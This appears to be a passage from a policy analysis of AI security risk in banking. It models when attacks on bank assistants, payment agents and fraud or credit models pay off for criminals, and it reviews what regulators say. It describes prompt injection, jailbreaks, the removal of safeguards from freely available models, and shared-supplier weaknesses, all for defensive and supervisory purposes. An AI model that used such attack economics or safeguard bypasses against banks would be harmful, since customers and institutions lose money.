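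Agents may also make banks' existing fraud detectors less effective. Speakers at an American Banker conference warned that banks had built their defences for human customers. A detector trained on how people type, hesitate and move around an app may flag an honest customer's agent as suspicious. If the bank then adjusts the detector to allow agents, a criminal's program will be harder to spot.

In response, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them, Mills reports. Bank of America has also told customers to stop sharing their banking passwords (Collins, 2026). But bank executives expect customers to want agents, and most banks already allow them read-only access or are moving towards it, like the access they give to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access can't make a payment, but an attacker who fools it may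 still be able to steal the customer's financial details.

Robinhood, a US brokerage, allows more. American Banker reports that the company offers separate accounts for agents, with their own funds, spending limits and a switch that cuts the agent off. An attacker who fools the agent should not be able to take more than the account holds, but the customer bears the loss.

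## Whether the trend makes banks less secure

The argument that banks are becoming less secure has four premises:

1. Attacks on models are getting cheaper.
2. Attacks carry over from one model to another, and many banks buy from the same few suppliers.
3. Banks are giving models more tasks in which a mistake costs money.
4. New attacks appear faster than banks repair the weaknesses.

If all four premises are true, banks stand to lose more to attacks on their models. Published fraud figures don't separate such losses from other fraud, so nobody can check this conclusion directly. It depends on the premises, each of which is only partly true.

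### The attacker's balance

Most people who attack a bank want money, so it helps to work out when an attack pays. Suppose an attacker spends $C$ to find an attack and $c$ each time they use it. They can use it $n$ times before the bank blocks it. Each use succeeds with probability $p$, and each success brings in $L$. The expected gain is

$$n\,p\,L - (C + n\,c).$$

The figures in this table are invented.

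| Case | n | p | L | c | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack | 100 | 2% | $500 | $0.10 | $100 | $890 |
| Attack that is expensive to find | 100 | 2% | $500 | $0.10 | $10,000 | −$9,010 |
| Cheap attack, payments capped at $50 | 100 | 2% | $50 | $0.10 | $100 | −$10 |
| Cheap attack, blocked after 10 uses | 10 | 2% | $500 | $0.10 | $100 | −$1 |

A bank has the most control over $L$ and $n$, because it can cap payments or hold them for a day and can watch for repeated attempts. It has some control over $p$ through its choice of model and filters, and it can raise $c$ by requiring a verified account for each attempt. $C$ depends mainly on the model's developer, although a bank can raise it a little by giving attackers less feedback.

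These measures work better together. The $50 cap makes the attack unprofitable only if the bank also blocks it within about 110 uses. An attacker who gets 200 uses would expect to gain $80 despite the cap.

An attack can also cost the bank money when the attacker expects to make a loss. With the cap, the attacker expects to lose $10 but still takes an average of $100 from the bank. An expected loss also won't deter someone who wants to disrupt a bank rather than rob it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that geopolitical tensions have raised the risk of cyber-attacks, and the people behind those attacks may not care about profit.

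### Are attacks getting cheaper?

The Bank of England gives three reasons why restrictions on the most capable AI models will probably delay misuse rather than prevent it. Attackers can get around the restrictions, for instance by bypassing safeguards or taking over a customer's account. Models are becoming cheaper to run. Freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the best restricted ones, and the safeguards on these freely available models are often easy to remove.

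The Bank was writing about hacking, but attackers can also use the same models to search for attacks on other models. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant a bank keeps for several years will become easier to attack.

Against this, the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak, as tests by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute indicate.

This progress gives banks limited protection. Both tests concerned dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, and developers train models and filters to recognise those subjects. A message asking a customer to confirm their identity or a request to change the account number on an invoice involves no forbidden subject. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant hardly had to search for an attack. So $C$ may be close to zero for a badly designed bank assistant, even if its model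 is very expensive to jailbreak.

Nobody appears to have published comparable prices for attacks on fraud detectors and credit models. Better tools have probably made these attacks cheaper too, but this is a guess.

### What sharing a supplier changes

An attacker who has paid to find an attack on one bank can try it on others for little more than the cost of using it. The expensive attack in the table needs about 1,010 uses to break even, but a single bank blocks it after 100. If 11 banks use the same assistant and each blocks the attack after 100 uses, the attacker gets 1,100 uses and expects to gain $890, the same as from using the cheap attack on one bank.

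This calculation assumes that the attack works equally well at every bank, but the evidence on transfer is mixed. Banks that buy the same model give it different instructions, tools and filters. Many also train fraud detectors on their own customers' payments, so their detectors may differ even if the software is the same. If the success rate at every bank after the first were 1% instead of 2%, the attacker would need 20 banks rather than 11 to make a profit. If the first bank warned the others as soon as it noticed the attack, the attacker might make no profit.

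Sharing a supplier also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance of a serious attack in any year. On average, attackers hit one bank a year, whether or not the banks share a model. If the banks' risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that attackers hit at least one bank and almost no chance that they hit all 20. If the banks all use the same model with the same weakness, there may be a 95% chance that attackers hit none of them and a 5% chance that they hit all 20.

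An individual bank might not care which of these situations it is in, but the authorities responsible for the whole financial system must. In one of the Bank of England's hacking scenarios, large banks defend themselves well, but the damage still spreads through the suppliers and software they share.

Using separate models would not necessarily make banks safer on average. A large supplier can spend more on safeguards than a small bank, and can repair a weakness for all its customers at once. If 20 banks each built their own assistant, attackers would probably find some that were poorly defended. But a shared supplier is also a more valuable target, because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against many customers.

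### How much money models can lose

US regulators are encouraging banks to use more AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, supports "responsible innovation" in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026). The report mentions generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI as ways to automate core operations and customer service.

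Banks are adopting autonomous AI faster in some parts of the business than in others. The Bank of England describes payments as an area of rapid innovation in autonomous AI. Trading firms mostly use such systems for research, coding and other lower-risk work rather than for fully autonomous trading.

A bank can give a model a task that involves money without exposing much of that money. In the table, a payment cap turned the attacker's profit of $890 into a loss of $10 without making the model any harder to fool. Banks can also have a person approve large or unusual payments. The International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England have both noted a tension between probabilistic AI systems and payment systems that need predictable results. Ordinary software that checks each payment against fixed rules, as in one arm of the APort Vault test, removes much of this tension.

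But limiting the payments an assistant can make doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A limit would have made no difference at bunq, where the danger was a phishing message.

An agent that can pay no more than $50 is of little use to a business customer, so the bank will be under pressure to raise the cap, especially if nothing has gone wrong for a year. But a year without trouble is weak evidence that a higher cap would be safe, because the low cap may have made attacks not worth the effort.

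### Whether repairs keep up

The clearest evidence that banks fix weaknesses too slowly concerns ordinary software. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, discusses it in a warning on *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they disclose the flaw publicly. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a serious flaw into a working attack, but the most capable AI models can now do it in minutes or hours.

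AI also finds more flaws. The Bank of England cites Mozilla, which reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. A bank has to confirm that each flaw is real, work out which systems it affects, and then prepare, test and install a repair. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that if too many urgent repairs arrive together, banks may have to choose between leaving flaws unrepaired and installing repairs without testing them, which could cause outages.

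Models are harder to repair than ordinary software in some ways and easier in others. Prompt injection has no quick fix, and neither does the long wait before a lender learns which loans will default. But a bank can switch off an assistant or remove one of its permissions in minutes.

The delay before anyone acts may matter more than the time the repair takes, as when Cline ignored a private warning. Every use of the attack during that delay adds to $n$. If a bank's assistant shows customers phishing messages, the bank may not find out until customers complain, and a faster repair process won't shorten that delay.

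### Ordinary fraud as the alternative

Even a profitable attack on a model makes sense for a criminal only if it earns more than the alternatives. If a week of ordinary phishing would earn $2,000 (another invented figure), a week-long attack that earns $890 isn't worthwhile. People also remain easy to fool, as the impersonation scam at the Italian bank showed.

AI may also be making ordinary fraud easier. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC found AI could facilitate fraud and make it easier for new attackers to start. Criminals may therefore have even less reason to learn how to attack a bank's models, but the bank would still lose money to ordinary fraud.

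Attacking models could become more attractive relative to ordinary fraud if banks get better at stopping that fraud. Attacks on assistants can also reach many people cheaply, as the two-cent transfer at bunq suggests. *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, includes economic incentives among the factors that will determine how AI affects cyber risk in the medium term.

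The argument is therefore most convincing for assistants and agents. An agent that can make payments gives a bank a new way to lose money, even if the agent is hard to fool. For fraud detectors and credit models, the evidence doesn't show that attacks are becoming cheaper or that criminals prefer them to simpler kinds of fraud. In either case, greater exposure increases losses only if the bank fails to limit how much each attack can take and how often attacks can succeed.

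### What supervisors worry about

Supervisors have written far more about criminals using AI to hack banks than about attacks on banks' own models. The ESRB adopted its warning in June 2026 and published it in July. MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, reports that the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

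Nearly all of the European Systemic Risk Board's warning concerns flaws in software. The main exception is its observation that financial institutions find it hard to keep track of where they use AI, because it is in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and links with other companies. This matters for attacks on models too, since a bank can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know it has.

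The European Central Bank had already asked the largest banks it supervises for a plan to deal with the new threats by 31 October 2026. The request also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, as Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks*.

The Bank of England's July report has the same emphasis. It sets out three scenarios, which differ in how quickly AI improves, how soon attackers get it and how well firms adapt. In the best one, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle one, trouble at shared suppliers disrupts several firms at once. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up and the risk of an attack on the whole system rises. Banks have to install more fixes in all three, so mistakes and outages increase even in the best one.

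Two days later Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee about the limits attackers still faced. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), he said that the best models were expensive to use at scale, that access to the most powerful ones was restricted, and that success in simulations did not show they could reliably attack well-defended targets. He did not expect these limits to last indefinitely.

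The Bank of England comes closest to discussing attacks on banks' own models in a short passage on payments by autonomous AI. The Bank asks how banks will establish who authorised a payment, trace it, detect fraud and decide who is liable. Those questions arise when an attacker fools a payment agent, but also when an agent makes a mistake.

Attackers could jailbreak a developer's model and use it to help hack a bank. The Bank of England lists bypassing safeguards among the ways that attackers could gain access to hacking abilities. Better safeguards against jailbreaks can therefore protect banks from hackers even if they do little for the banks' own assistants.

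In October 2026 supervisors began asking more about agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology or agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report also mentions a recent hack on South Korean banks in which the attacker probably used two AI tools, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

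According to a Chinese news summary, CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), US regulators asked whether banks set clear limits on what their AI systems may do, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, whether they can audit decisions afterwards and whether they can shut a system down quickly. The regulators were gathering information and had not issued binding new rules. All four questions apply to attacks on a bank's agents as well as to accidents. In the attacker's balance, for instance, limits reduce $L$ and a quick shutdown reduces $n$.

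### What the rules cover

The EU's main law on the subject is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The European Systemic Risk Board describes it as a comprehensive framework for identifying, managing and monitoring risks to financial institutions' information technology, including cyber-attacks. A bank's AI assistant is part of that technology, so a prompt injection that made it leak customers' data should fall within the law's scope. But a borrower who fools a credit model with a false income figure hasn't interfered with a computer system in the usual sense, so a bank would more naturally treat that as loan fraud.

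In April 2026 three US federal agencies replaced model risk guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which includes most fraud detectors and credit models. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for it. The excluded systems include customer assistants and payment agents, which give the strongest reason to think banks' exposure is growing.

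Even for the models it covers, the guidance is mainly about unintentional errors. It recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data or market conditions change. That list doesn't include attempts to fool the model. A bank could follow the guidance carefully and still never test its credit model with the kind of attack Zeng and colleagues used.

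The Federal Reserve also recommends considering the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A bank can't easily do this for models outside its own business, so it may not know how many competitors have the same weakness. For models bought from suppliers, the guidance recommends that banks understand the design and monitor the results, even though the supplier may keep the code and data secret.

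The guidance is not compulsory, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has now published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

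The federal agencies may yet address generative AI and agents. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a formal request for information on how banks use both.

Singapore has taken a broader approach. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, the authority would ask financial institutions to keep an inventory of the AI they use, which would help with the visibility problem the ESRB describes.

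### Insurance, health care and public benefits

In August 2026, European supervisors extended their warnings about AI and cyber risk beyond banks, urging action in insurance and investment too, as Srinivasan (2026) reports in *European regulators call for stronger governance across financial sector*. How far the argument about banks' models applies elsewhere depends on who supplies the inputs, how much an attacker can gain and whether anyone can limit the loss.

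Insurance is the industry most like banking. Strangers submit claims, a successful attack earns the attacker money, and an insurer can cap automatic payouts and have a person examine large claims. Insurers have more time to check, because claimants expect to wait days for a payment, while shoppers expect a card to work in seconds. But a claim may include photographs of a damaged car or house, so the early research on images is more relevant to insurers' models than to most of a bank's payment models.

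In health care, the argument applies well to billing, where a dishonest clinic might look for claims that an automatic check approves, but poorly to models that help with diagnosis or treatment. An attacker usually gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis, so attacks for profit should be rare, but a single one could kill someone. A payment cap can't limit that harm. The nearest equivalent is having a clinician check the model's advice, which works only if the clinician would notice the error without the model.

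Agencies that pay public benefits face many of the same attackers as banks, as ID.me's experience with unemployment claims showed, but they are less free to turn applicants away. A bank can lower $p$ by rejecting more of its doubtful applicants, who may be able to go to another bank. Someone wrongly refused unemployment benefit has nowhere else to apply and may need the money that week. Benefit agencies can share suppliers too, so a mask or deepfake that got past ID.me's face check in one state might have worked in others.
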